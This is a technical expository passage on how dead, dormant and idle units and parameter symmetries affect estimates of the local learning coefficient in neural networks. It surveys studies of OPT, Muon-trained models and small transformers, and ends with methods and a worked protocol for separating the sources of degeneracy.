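Researchers have counted idle units in networks far larger than those in the grokking experiments, usually to save computation or to keep a network able to learn. The share of units that are idle ranges from almost none to most of a layer, depending on the activation function, the optimizer and the definition of "idle".

### Dead neurons in language models

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) reports counts of dead units in OPT, a family of language models that use ReLU. It covers models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and treats a unit as dead if it never activated on more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of varied text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the units were dead. All the dead units were in the first half of the network, and larger models tended to have more of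 them. The 350-million-parameter model had none. It applies LayerNorm at a different point in each block from the other models, so a small design choice may affect whether units die.

A feed-forward layer in the largest model has 36,864 units, and each live unit can contribute at most about 9,200 to λ. If 70% of the units are dead, the layer's highest possible λ falls by nearly 240 million. This is about 200 times the reduction from the built-in symmetries of one of the model's attention layers.

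Voita and colleagues note that some of these units may respond to patterns too rare to occur in their sample. A unit that activates on one token in 20 million has a 37% chance of never activating in the sample. But OPT trained on 180 billion tokens, so such a unit would have activated about 9,000 times during training and could have learned something. It is therefore counted as live in the exact λ.

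Voita and colleagues' explanation is that early layers detect simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a large model has more units than it needs for them. On this account, the number of dead units partly reflects what the task requires. Training settings also affect the number. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on activations, which reduces the computation needed to run them. At the recommended penalty, over 30% of units were dead, and stronger penalties increased the number. A unit counted as dead if it stayed silent for one training step of about a million tokens, which is a looser definition than the one used for OPT.

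### Gated units and the optimizer

Most current language models use gated units instead of ReLU. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as models with the most common kind, SwiGLU. Such a unit has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and its output is

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and more in the early layers of Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. It suggests SiLU as the reason for the difference. However, SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs but exactly zero only when the input is zero. A count of exact zeros would therefore find almost no dead neurons in a SiLU network, even if many units had no practical effect.

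Gating also changes the geometry when all of a unit's weights are near zero. *Dead Directions* (2026) derives that the output is then a product of three small factors instead of two. With one weight of each kind and a target of zero, the rule for products gives λ = 1/2 with or without gating, but gating raises m from 2 to 3.

To avoid the problem of exact zeros, *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) calls a unit dead if its weights persistently receive both weak gradients and small updates. The paper studies Muon, an increasingly popular optimizer for language models. Muon adjusts each weight matrix's update as a whole so that it has equal strength in every direction. In a matrix with more rows than columns, some rows can still receive much smaller updates than others. Each row belongs to one unit, so a unit with small updates learns slowly, which can keep its later updates small too.

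Some open models trained with Muon have dead units, mostly in early layers. In Rnj-1, one such model, fewer than 0.1% of units were dead beyond the tenth layer. The sets of dead units found with different datasets overlapped by 99.7%, so these units did not appear dead simply because of the kind of text used.

The Aurora optimizer gives every row of a weight matrix an update of equal size. It prevented neuron death in all the reported experiments, and a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained with Aurora scored 9.1 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than one trained with Muon. This suggests that the dead units would have been useful for the task, although the gain may have other causes, since Aurora also changes the updates of live units. The free weights of dead units are good evidence that non-structural degeneracy occurs in real language models, because this degeneracy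 depends on how the optimizer distributes its updates.

### Dormant units and loss of plasticity

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a measure that doesn't require exact zeros. For unit i in a layer of H units, with activation h_i(x) on input x, the score is

s_i = E|h_i(x)| / ((1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(x)|).

The score s_i is unit i's average activity relative to the layer's average. A unit is τ-dormant if s_i ≤ τ. Setting τ = 0 includes only units that are zero on every input tested, and a positive τ adds units with weak or rare activity.

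Using τ = 0, Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units rose steadily in networks learning to play Atari games. This seems to happen mainly because such a network learns from targets based on its own changing estimates. In an image classifier with fixed labels, the share fell during training. When they repeatedly shuffled the labels, it rose sharply each time. Replacing ReLU with another activation function reduced dormancy only slightly. Removing units as they became dormant didn't affect the agents' performance.

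The number of idle units can rise or fall between checkpoints, so their contribution to λ doesn't reliably cancel when checkpoints are compared. For example, Sokar and colleagues' remedy for dormant units periodically gives them new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. With τ = 0, this leaves the network's output on the data unchanged, but it turns dead units into disconnected ones and can raise λ by up to 1/2 for each outgoing weight.

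Dormancy is one possible cause of loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning from new data. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages, using 5 billion tokens per language in each cycle. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually became slower at learning it, the smallest after the first cycle and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh. Plasticity loss also occurred when the mix of languages stayed constant.

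Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured dormant units, weight growth and collapsed attention heads in models that use GELU, a smooth activation function, but found no conclusive evidence of what slows learning. If flat directions were the cause, we might expect the local learning coefficient (LLC) to fall before learning slows, because weights that don't affect the loss receive almost no gradient.

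### Dead and dormant units in a finite-sample estimate

A dormant unit, unlike a dead one, counts as fully live in the exact λ. But an estimate of λ can miss much of the dormant unit's contribution, as it can for weak input directions.

If changing one outgoing weight raises the loss by the mean square of the resulting change in the output, then the curvature K in the sampling formula is the unit's mean squared activation. The weight should add 1/2 to the estimate. With a million examples, the standard β and a tether of strength 1, it adds half of that when K is about 7 × 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the share of the 1/2 that the estimate would include.

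| Activity of the unit | Mean activation (absolute) | Mean square | Share in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on one example in 1,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻³ | 99% |
| 0.002 on half of the examples | 0.001 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 22% |
| SwiGLU, g·x always −10, u·x either 1 or −1 | 0.0005 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 3% |
| 1 on one example in 10 million | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 1% |
| Dead | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The first two units have the same dormancy score, but one counts almost fully toward the λ estimate and the other contributes little. The score depends on the average activation, whereas curvature depends on the average squared activation, which gives more weight to rare, strong activity. We therefore can't use a dormancy count to determine how much of λ an estimate has missed.

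The third unit is never exactly zero, but the estimate is almost the same as if it were dead. With smooth activations, most dead units therefore no longer affect the exact λ, but they still affect estimates. A sample of a million examples will usually contain none that activate the fourth unit. Such an estimate would be almost the same whether the silent OPT units are completely dead or only rarely active, although the difference could change the exact λ by millions.

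### LLC curves of two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2025) estimates the LLC throughout the training of two models. One is a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. The other has 51,717 parameters and learns linear regression from examples in its input. Each input contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the four coordinates of x plus noise. The weights change from one input to the next, so the model has to infer them from the earlier pairs.

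Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and divided training into stages at its plateaus. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Learns common short sequences |
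| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Forms previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Forms induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicts about zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Learns from the examples in its input |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs |
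| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | More weights collapse |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | None found |

The evidence for the language model's stages is fairly specific. Near the end of LM1, the model's predictions come closest to matching how often one token follows another. During LM2, removing positional information starts to increase the loss, and the model gets better at common sequences of three and four tokens. In LM3 and LM4, two first-layer heads learn to attend to the preceding token. In LM4, two second-layer heads learn to find earlier occurrences of the current token. Together these heads form an induction circuit, which lets the model continue a sequence it has already seen. At the same time, its predictions late in a text improve relative to its early ones.

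The main stages recurred in all five training runs of each model. For the regression model, the standard deviation between repeated estimates averaged 4.2, so the fall of 12.3 in LR3 is about three times the typical noise. Two of this model's four stage boundaries were clearly visible in the loss, and only one was visible in measures of curvature.

Some sources of non-structural degeneracy can't explain the language model's curve, because the model has no feed-forward units that could die, its built-in symmetries stay the same, and the data distribution doesn't change. But heads and normalization channels can still become idle, and the scale of the weights can change.

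The estimates also cover only a small part of the geometry. The rise of 8.62 in LM4 corresponds to about 17 additional squared terms, while the four heads of the induction circuit have about 131,000 weights. At this model's settings, a direction contributes less than half of what it should unless K exceeds roughly 2, so the curve mainly reflects the steepest directions.

### Weight collapse in the regression model

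Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression model's LLC falls by 56.4, a third of its earlier gain. During this period, most of the weights in the final LayerNorm and the unembedding, the matrix that produces the prediction, go to zero. The prediction ends up depending on only a handful of the model's 64 channels. The collapse later spreads to earlier LayerNorms, especially the one before the first attention layer. Hoogland and colleagues used neither weight decay nor dropout, so the collapse must come from the training process itself.

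Other parts of the model begin to collapse earlier. The embedding, which turns each x or y into a vector, initially uses five dimensions. By the end of LR2, one of them accounts for only about 3% of the variance, compared with roughly 24% for each of the others. The positional encoding also becomes low-dimensional. The paper dates this mainly to LR2 and LR3, whereas the forum post *stagewise development in neural networks* places it in LR4. This collapse is probably gradual and doesn't match the LLC stages neatly.

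Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that these changes explain part of the fall in the LLC. They argue that, for two linear maps in a row, λ falls by half the number of the second map's outputs when the first map's rank falls by one. The span rule gives this result if the first map is frozen, but the reduction may be much smaller if both maps can vary. In the earlier 4 × 4 linear network, where the target and second layer have rank 2, lowering the first layer's rank from 4 to 3 reduces λ by 0.5, not 2.

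The final LayerNorm raises a more serious problem. Each channel affects the prediction through the product of a LayerNorm gain a and an unembedding weight b. If the correct product is p, the loss near the solution contains the term (ab − p)². When the channels vary independently, each adds 1/2 to λ even if a and b both shrink to zero, as in Skalse's learner.

The estimate does fall, however. With this model's settings, a direction with K = 1 adds about 0.33 to the estimate, so a channel with a = 1 and b = 0 also adds about 0.33. A channel with a = b = 0 adds only about 0.015. If all 64 channels went from the first state to the second, the estimate would fall by about 20 while their exact contribution stayed the same. This is more than the whole fall in LR3 and nearly half the fall in LR4.

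The exact λ could still fall because some weights in earlier layers stop affecting the output once no later layer uses their channels. Each gain in the LayerNorm before an attention layer multiplies one channel of the input to the query, key and value matrices. If a gain becomes exactly zero, 192 weights in those matrices lose their effect, except through the LayerNorm's bias.

But a small gain isn't enough to establish this. Dividing the gain and the LayerNorm's bias for that channel by ten and multiplying the 192 weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling makes the loss steeper in the gain but a hundred times flatter in each of the 192 weights, which could lower the estimate without changing λ. In the unembedding, Hoogland and colleagues checked the products of gains and weights and found that the products had collapsed too. For the earlier layers, they plotted the LayerNorm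 gains and biases but not the products.

Attention heads could lower the estimate in a similar way. Several heads come to attend to a fixed position regardless of the input. When a head gives one of two positions 99% of its attention, the loss is over 600 times flatter in its query and key weights than when it splits its attention equally. Those weights still count toward the exact λ, but they may add little to a sampler's estimate. Hoogland and colleagues also argue that positions a head ignores no longer constrain its value weights. However, all positions share these weights, so they become free only in directions that no other position uses.

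The algorithm probably simplified, and weights probably also became idle. The function did change, because the loss on typical inputs continued to fall while predictions for unusually large inputs got worse. A model that uses only a few channels and depends on its inputs being their usual size has arguably learned a simpler, more specialized method. But the size of the fall in the estimate of λ doesn't measure this simplification, because collapsing weights can lower the estimate even when λ stays the same.

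Measures of curvature don't settle the question either. From about step 120,000, they rise while the LLC continues to fall. Total curvature did the same late in the training of the quadratic grokking networks. This could happen if the few channels still in use became more sensitive while the others became flat.

### Coincidence and cause

Hoogland and colleagues used the word "drives" in an earlier version of their paper's title to link degeneracy to stagewise development. The published title only joins the two with "and", and they describe their evidence as suggestive. A circuit might change the landscape's geometry as it forms, or degeneracy might influence which circuit training finds. A third change, such as growth in the weights, could affect both the circuit and the degeneracy estimate.

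A simpler explanation for the order of the language model's stages is that some abilities depend on others. The model can't learn common sequences well until it uses information about position, and its induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Each ability can improve quickly once its prerequisites are in place. Many measurements of the network would change at those times, whether or not degeneracy helped cause the transitions.

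Hoogland and colleagues drew the stage boundaries first and then searched for developments, which makes some matches easier to find. In a one-layer language model, the LLC fell between steps 400 and 900 for reasons they didn't investigate. The two-layer model learned to predict from the current token over the same period, but its LLC rose.

The late fall in the regression model is also hard to derive from the Bayesian theory. A Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the solution with lower λ at equal loss, so we wouldn't expect it to settle at one with higher λ first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that differences between gradient descent and Bayesian learning may explain why the regression model does. They add that their arguments about collapse require the weights to become exactly zero, and that other changes may have contributed to the fall.

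## Methods for separating the sources of degeneracy

The regression transformer's LLC curve doesn't show how much of the late drop came from a simpler algorithm and how much from idle or rescaled weights. To separate such causes, researchers can remove one source of degeneracy, or change the conditions that produce it, and check whether λ changes by the predicted amount.

### Subtracting the built-in symmetries

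The method that takes the least computation is to list the architecture's continuous symmetries and count the independent directions, g, in which they move the trained weights. λ can then be at most (D − g)/2, where D is the number of parameters, so if λ is lower, something other than these symmetries must account for the difference. To find g at a particular solution, we can apply a very small version of each symmetry and count how many of the resulting weight changes are linearly independent. This count leaves out symmetries that don't move the weights at that solution, such as rescaling a unit whose weights are all zero.

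The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes the case of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that keeps a pretrained matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it. If the thin matrices have inner dimension r, inserting an invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between them leaves their product unchanged, which gives r² free directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, there are 131,072 trainable weights and 256 free directions, so the highest possible λ is 65,408 instead of 65,536.

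A 1% underestimate here would be an error of about 650, five times the symmetry's effect of 128. Comparing two solutions of the same architecture is therefore safer, because the symmetry's effect usually cancels. Differences in idle units, the span of the hidden activations and estimator error can still affect the comparison.

### Building or training networks without symmetries

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) changed the architecture to remove parameter symmetries. One of their designs fixes some entries of each weight matrix at random values before training. Every unit has its own pattern of fixed entries, so no two units are interchangeable. The fixed values have to be large to have much effect, such as around 1 when trained weights are around 0.03. The other design replaces the activation function with one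 that mixes the units through a fixed random matrix. They proved that this function has no swap or rescaling symmetries. For the fixed-weight design, they proved only that it removes swap symmetries, though they expect it to remove rescaling symmetries too.

Swaps don't affect λ, so only the loss of rescaling matters here. Fixing one incoming weight of the earlier ten-input ReLU unit at a nonzero value leaves 11 parameters instead of 12 and prevents rescaling, so λ is still 11/2. Because λ now equals half the number of parameters, any shortfall below that must come from something other than rescaling. Fixing more weights would restrict which functions the unit can compute.

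In tests on image and graph data, the networks with fixed weights could be averaged in pairs with little or no loss of performance. They did better when averaged than ordinary networks whose units an algorithm had first reordered to match. This result concerns how separate solutions are arranged, and none of the experiments measures λ. The method leaves dead and disconnected units in place, and using it means studying a new network instead of the one we wanted to understand.

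Low-dimensional data can partly restore the symmetry between units that fixed random weights remove. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reports experiments with layers of 64 units and fixed random weights. Swapping any two units raised the loss substantially when the data varied in 32 dimensions, but many swaps raised it only slightly when the data varied in two.

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, object that most symmetries of a complicated model are unknown, so nobody can design them away one by one. Their method, syre, needs no list. It trains on

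ℓ(θ + θ0) + γ|θ|²

where ℓ is the original loss, θ are the weights, γ is the strength of weight decay and θ0 is a small random vector drawn once. This amounts to weight decay towards a random point instead of zero. If the original loss has only countably many reflection symmetries, which include swaps and sign flips, the new objective almost surely has none. For continuous families such as rotations, Ziyin and colleagues also give each weight a slightly different decay strength.

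Syre is meant to stop training from getting stuck. Two identical units receive identical gradients, so gradient descent never separates them, but syre makes their gradients differ. In a test on handwritten digits, ordinary networks that started with many identical units stayed trapped at a higher loss, while networks trained with syre reached the same loss however many units started identical.

Syre can prevent some duplicates from forming, but it removes symmetries only from the training objective. The network's function still has them, and they still lower the λ of the data loss by g/2. Including the decay term in the measured loss would typically add curvature in every direction. λ would then be D/2, and all degeneracy, including the learned part, would disappear.

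### Measuring on the quotient space

We can also treat all equivalent weight settings as one point, without changing the network. This gives the quotient space. For the single ReLU unit with loss (ab − 1)², the quotient has one coordinate, p = ab, and the loss is (p − 1)². Its curvature is 2 at every solution, while the curvature in the original weights varies between solutions.

*Hide & Seek* (Da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) applies this idea to sharpness in transformers. Earlier work had found only a weak correlation between flatness and generalization in these models, which the paper attributes to the large symmetries of attention. Its measure follows approximate geodesics, where a geodesic is the straightest possible path on the quotient space. A first-order approximation gives existing scale-adjusted measures of sharpness. With higher-order terms, the measure correlated strongly with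 generalization in transformers trained on text and on images.

Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, proved that if small deviations from a perfect fit don't grow on average under stochastic gradient descent, the total curvature on the quotient is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. In a ten-unit ReLU network trained on 25 examples, all 11 stable combinations of B and η satisfied this bound. The theory covers only points where the symmetries act freely, so it excludes points where a unit's weights are all zero. The total curvature also can't be used to count dead units, because directions without curvature add nothing to it.

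Curvature on the quotient still depends on how we measure distance. If the target is p = 3, the curvature is 2 in the coordinate p but 18 in log p. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* proposes measuring distance by how much the network's function changes, which removes the arbitrary choice of coordinate.

For λ, the quotient adds nothing to subtraction where the symmetries act freely, because it only drops coordinates that never affected the loss.

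### Classifying flat directions one at a time

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) tries to identify the source of each flat direction separately. A detector first finds a candidate direction, such as one along which a layer's inputs or gradients hardly vary. The method then moves the weights some distance along that direction and measures how much a further small step changes the predictions.

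If a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, increasing both in proportion to t changes the output by an amount proportional to t^k, where k is 2 for ReLU and 3 for squared ReLU. The response, meaning the derivative of the output with respect to t, therefore has a square that grows like t^(2(k−1)). This growth rate identifies such a unit, because the response stays close to zero along a symmetry.

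In a fine-tuned image transformer, Shirodkar found no hidden units with collapsed weights in any of the 12 blocks. The response along LayerNorm's free directions was at least 10,000 times weaker than along a direction in use, and the response to rotating queries and keys together was about a million times weaker. Transformers trained from scratch with weight decay contained collapsed units, and the measured k was 3.00 for squared ReLU and about 2.02 for GELU. Unlike symmetries, collapsed units appear only as training compresses the network. In one run, the number of dead directions rose from 188 to 562.

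The classification can confuse symmetries with ReLU units. A symmetry whose orbit is curved can produce the same growth rate as a collapsed ReLU unit, and then only the size of the response distinguishes them. A ReLU unit that is dead with a margin doesn't respond, so it looks like a symmetry in this test.

Shirodkar also estimates λ by starting from D/2 and subtracting (1/2 − 1/(2k)) for each dead direction. On small transformers trained on modular addition, this estimate and the sampled LLC both completely separated two families of optimizers. The two measures' rankings of seven models had a correlation of 0.71, but within a run the measures moved in opposite directions.

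The formula probably subtracts too little. One example is a squared-ReLU unit with one outgoing weight, n incoming weights (n at least 3) and no bias. Near the point where all these weights are zero, the loss grows like the outgoing weight squared times the fourth power of the incoming weight vector's length. The whole unit then adds 1/2 to λ, which is n/2 below the regular value. If the unit counts as one dead direction, the formula subtracts only 1/3.

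### Deleting and merging idle units

For idle units, a more direct method is to remove them and estimate λ again. We first run the network on all the data and record every unit's output. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives the rules for simplifying the network:

- Delete a unit whose outgoing weights are zero.
- Replace a unit whose output never changes with a bias in the next layer. For a dead unit that bias is zero.
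- Merge units with the same input by adding their outgoing weights. If one ReLU unit's input is c times the other's, with c > 0, multiply its outgoing weights by c first.
- Look for opposite pairs, because max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z. Two such units can together do no more than pass on a linear term.

Removing the units should not change the loss on the data, which is easy to check. We then estimate λ again with the same sampler settings. It should fall by the amount the removed units contributed. Dead units contribute nothing to λ, but deleting them is still useful because it lowers the parameter count with which we compare λ.

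Most units in real networks are only nearly idle, so deleting them raises the loss slightly. With a million examples and the standard β, the sampler explores weights with excess loss on the order of 1/(nβ), about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, for each squared term. Deletions that raise the loss by much less than this should hardly affect the estimate.

The number of idle units can depend on the optimizer as well as the task. Shirodkar trained a squared-ReLU network with more units than its target needed, using weight decay. When the targets had no noise, stochastic gradient descent, Adam and AdamW all drove spare units to zero. With even a little noise in the targets, AdamW no longer did this, because its spare units fitted the noise. These units are active on the training data, so pruning would miss them, even though they contribute nothing to the true target.

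Pruning can also remove information we wanted to keep, since the number of idle units may reflect how few the learned algorithm needs.

### Letting only some weights vary

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimate λ for one part of a network. They choose a set of weights V, keep all other weights at their trained values and apply the volume law to V alone, which gives a weight-refined LLC. In practice, the sampler discards the part of each step that would move a frozen weight. A data-refined LLC instead uses the loss on a chosen dataset, and one can combine the two refinements.

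Freezing some weights removes any symmetry that requires frozen and free weights to change together. For example, if only the incoming weights of a ReLU unit can vary, the outgoing weights can't compensate for rescaling them. Chun uses this to isolate degeneracy caused by the data, since no other matrix can compensate for changes to a single free matrix. Degeneracy within the free weights V remains, including free directions from the inputs' limited span and the scale of weights before a normalization layer. If V is a whole attention head, the head's query–key and value–output symmetries also remain.

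The refined λ values of a network's parts, each measured with the other weights frozen, don't generally sum to the λ of the whole network. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has λ = 1/2 near a = b = 1. If either weight is frozen at 1, the loss as a function of the other also has λ = 1/2, so the refined values sum to 1. The sum can also be too small. The loss a²b² has λ = 1/2 near a = b = 0, but freezing either weight at 0 makes the loss constant, so the refined values sum to 0.

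Wang and colleagues studied the 16 heads of the two-layer language model described earlier. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves over training, the groups matched the heads' functions. In the second layer, heads that had memorized more common token sequences ended with higher LLCs, while induction heads and a head that matches brackets ended with lower ones.

Built-in symmetries can't explain these differences, because they lower λ by the same amount in every head whose matrices have full rank. Each head has 32,768 weights, and the reduction is 1,024. But a head that hardly affects the loss would also have a low estimate, whether or not its algorithm is simple. Wang and colleagues therefore compared their results with the effects of removing heads. They trust the order of their estimates more than the values. That is sensible because the estimate for the whole model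 rose by only about 58 during training, while a single head could contribute up to 15,360.

Shirodkar found that a count of directions weighted by curvature, ½ Σ K/(K + K0), closely tracked the refined estimates for individual parts of a network, with rank correlations of 0.82 for feed-forward layers and 0.79 for attention. A plain count of ranks or dead units had a correlation of 0.29. Refined estimates therefore seem to depend more on how sharply the loss curves than on how many directions are exactly free.

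Switching the data from general text to computer code lowered the estimates for second-layer heads that memorize sequences and raised those for induction heads. Two induction heads had nearly equal estimates on general text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. When Wang and colleagues removed that head, predictions worsened most on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. In this experiment, data-dependent degeneracy is useful because it shows which data a given set of weights matters for.

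Weights trained on general text may not minimize the loss on code, and λ is defined only at a minimum. The behavioral loss of Bushnaq and colleagues avoids this problem by using the trained network's own outputs as the targets, so the trained weights fit any dataset perfectly. On the training data, the resulting λ is at least as high as the λ of the training loss.

### Changing the data

The behavioral loss also allows a direct test for degeneracy caused by the data. We keep the trained weights, alter the inputs and measure λ again. Built-in symmetries should contribute the same amount. If a pixel is always blank and feeds 128 live ReLU units in the first layer, adding random ink to it should raise λ by 64, provided the ink varies enough for the sampler to detect the effect. New inputs may also activate dead units, which can raise λ further. We can't make a general prediction for learned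 degeneracy, because the effect depends on the algorithm.

Wang and Murfet used changes in the data to distinguish the two bracket algorithms, one that checks nesting and one that compares counts. They measured how 30 trained models responded to individual training strings and then generated more strings of the most informative types.

The first type consists of correctly nested strings with an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. Adding these strings raised the LLC of models that check nesting but hardly changed the LLC of models that compare counts. All 100 models trained on the new data learned to compare counts. Their average accuracy on strings that distinguish the two algorithms was 0.004, compared with 0.310 for models trained on the original data.

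Wang and Murfet expected the other type, strings with almost equal counts, to raise the LLC of models that compare counts. Instead, the LLC fell in all the models, and it fell most in those that check nesting. Retraining still shifted models towards nesting, with an average accuracy of 0.497, because the LLC of the nesting models had fallen relative to that of the counting models, as intended.

This is better evidence for Reading C than a match between curves, because the researchers changed λ and predicted the effect on learning. The architecture was the same throughout, so its symmetries can't explain why the two groups of models responded differently. Idle units could still explain the difference if the added strings activated more of them in one group, so counting idle units on each dataset would strengthen the result.

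Wang and Murfet chose their strings with susceptibilities, which measure the response to a very small change in the data. If a fraction h of the data comes from a new source, the susceptibility is the rate at which the average of a chosen quantity over the sampled weights changes as h increases from zero, divided by nβ. Researchers can calculate this rate from the covariance between the chosen quantity and the change in loss, so they don't have to sample again for every new source. When the chosen quantity is the excess loss of one component, *Structural Inference* (2025) describes the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

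The comparison is loose. If a direction has curvature K on the original data and K′ on the new data, its susceptibility is

−(K′ − K)/(2(nβ)²K).

The susceptibility isn't zero when K′ = 2K, although the direction adds 1/2 to λ on either dataset. Conversely, if the original loss doesn't depend on a direction, the excess loss can't respond and the susceptibility is zero, even though adding any data for which the loss depends on that direction would raise λ by 1/2. Susceptibilities of this kind therefore don't detect directions that are exactly free, including those of dead units.

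One solution is to choose a different quantity, such as the loss on data for which moving along the direction does change the loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) always uses the loss on some dataset as the quantity in its experiments. It also measures susceptibilities away from the training distribution, which helps when a change in the data is too small to reveal an effect.

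Susceptibilities track some learned structure. In the two-layer language model, Wang and Murfet changed how heavily training weighted tokens associated with repeated patterns. With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of two and four, they formed earlier, and the highest weight often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

### Baselines

A low λ is hard to interpret without a baseline. An untrained network can provide one because it has the same symmetries as the trained network and receives the same inputs. It isn't at a minimum of the training loss, but it is at a minimum of its own behavioral loss, so λ can be measured with the behavioral loss for both networks. The difference between the two values reflects what training changed, including units that became idle by accident. Training also changes the scale of the weights, so the sampler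 may make different errors on the two networks.

A network trained on random labels is a stricter comparison, because it has also fitted its data. The degeneracy caused by symmetries and by the span of the raw inputs then cancels. The degeneracy caused by idle units may not, because memorizing can require more units than learning a rule, as we saw with modular addition.

Adding idle units to a trained network tests the estimator. If the network has one output, adding ten disconnected units should raise λ by 5, and adding ten dead units shouldn't change it. The second test can fail even if the theory is right, because with a tether of strength 1, a completely free weight eventually drifts about 1 from its starting value, which may be enough to revive a dead unit. If the added dead units change the estimate, the network's original dead units may be distorting it too.

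### A worked protocol

One example is a ReLU network with 10 inputs, 7 hidden units and 1 output. It has 85 parameters, 12 for each hidden unit and one for the output bias. Three hidden units are live and bend in different places. Two are dead by a wide margin, one is disconnected, and one duplicates a live unit. The tenth input always equals the ninth, but the inputs otherwise fill a region that includes all the bends. The network fits its target exactly under squared loss.

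Because the inputs span only nine dimensions, each live unit adds 5 to λ instead of 5.5, and the duplicate adds 3 instead of 10/3. The disconnected unit and the output bias add 0.5 each. λ is therefore 15 + 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 19. Without any degeneracy, it would be 42.5.

The first step in the table accounts for rescaling by comparing λ with (D − g)/2. The last step varies the tenth input independently and uses the network's own outputs as targets.

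| Step | Parameters | Highest λ after rescaling | Predicted λ | Change in λ | Unexplained gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85 | 39 | 19 | – | 20 |
| Delete the two dead units | 61 | 28 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Delete the disconnected unit | 49 | 22.5 | 18.5 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Merge the duplicate | 37 | 17 | 15.5 | −3 | 1.5 |
| Vary the tenth input independently | 37 | 17 | 17 | +1.5 | 0 |

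Dead units contribute 11 to the gap that remains after rescaling, which is more than half of it, but removing them doesn't change λ. A researcher who looked only for changes in λ would therefore conclude that dead units don't matter, and one who looked only at the gap might attribute their contribution to a simple algorithm.

### Interactions, noise and the remainder

The contributions in the table depend on the order of the steps. If we vary the tenth input first, λ rises by 1.83 instead of 1.5, because the duplicate is still present and adds another 1/3. Merging the duplicate later lowers λ by 10/3 instead of 3. Both orders end at 17, so there is no single correct value for the data's contribution. We can instead measure λ with every combination of sources present or absent and report the interactions separately, which takes four measurements for two sources and 1,024 for ten.

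Rules for combining contributions to λ work only in some cases. Shirodkar adds the contributions when directions are independent and takes the smallest when the sets of solutions cross. This method gave the exact λ in 12 test cases but failed for linear networks with wide layers.

Noise is a problem even for this small network. An uncertainty of 0.86, as in Chun's doubtful LayerNorm result, would hide the disconnected unit's contribution of 0.5 and make the last step's change of 1.5 hard to detect. The spread of 4.2 between repeated estimates for the regression transformer is larger than every change in the table.

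Even with perfect estimates, a remaining gap might not be learned structure. A gap of 0.5 might come from two units that depend on each other in some learned way, but a unit that no example ever switches off would also produce it, because such a unit adds 5 to λ instead of 5.5. Shirodkar suggests comparing the total number of dead directions in each layer with the number that known mechanisms explain. This can show that the list of mechanisms is incomplete, but it doesn't reveal what is missing.

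A network can have a gap of zero and still have learned something. After the last step, λ is 17 for every target that needs three live units with different bends, whatever those units compute. To argue that part of λ comes from a particular algorithm, a researcher would have to propose the algorithm first, predict how λ should respond when the data or weights change, and show that idle units would respond differently.
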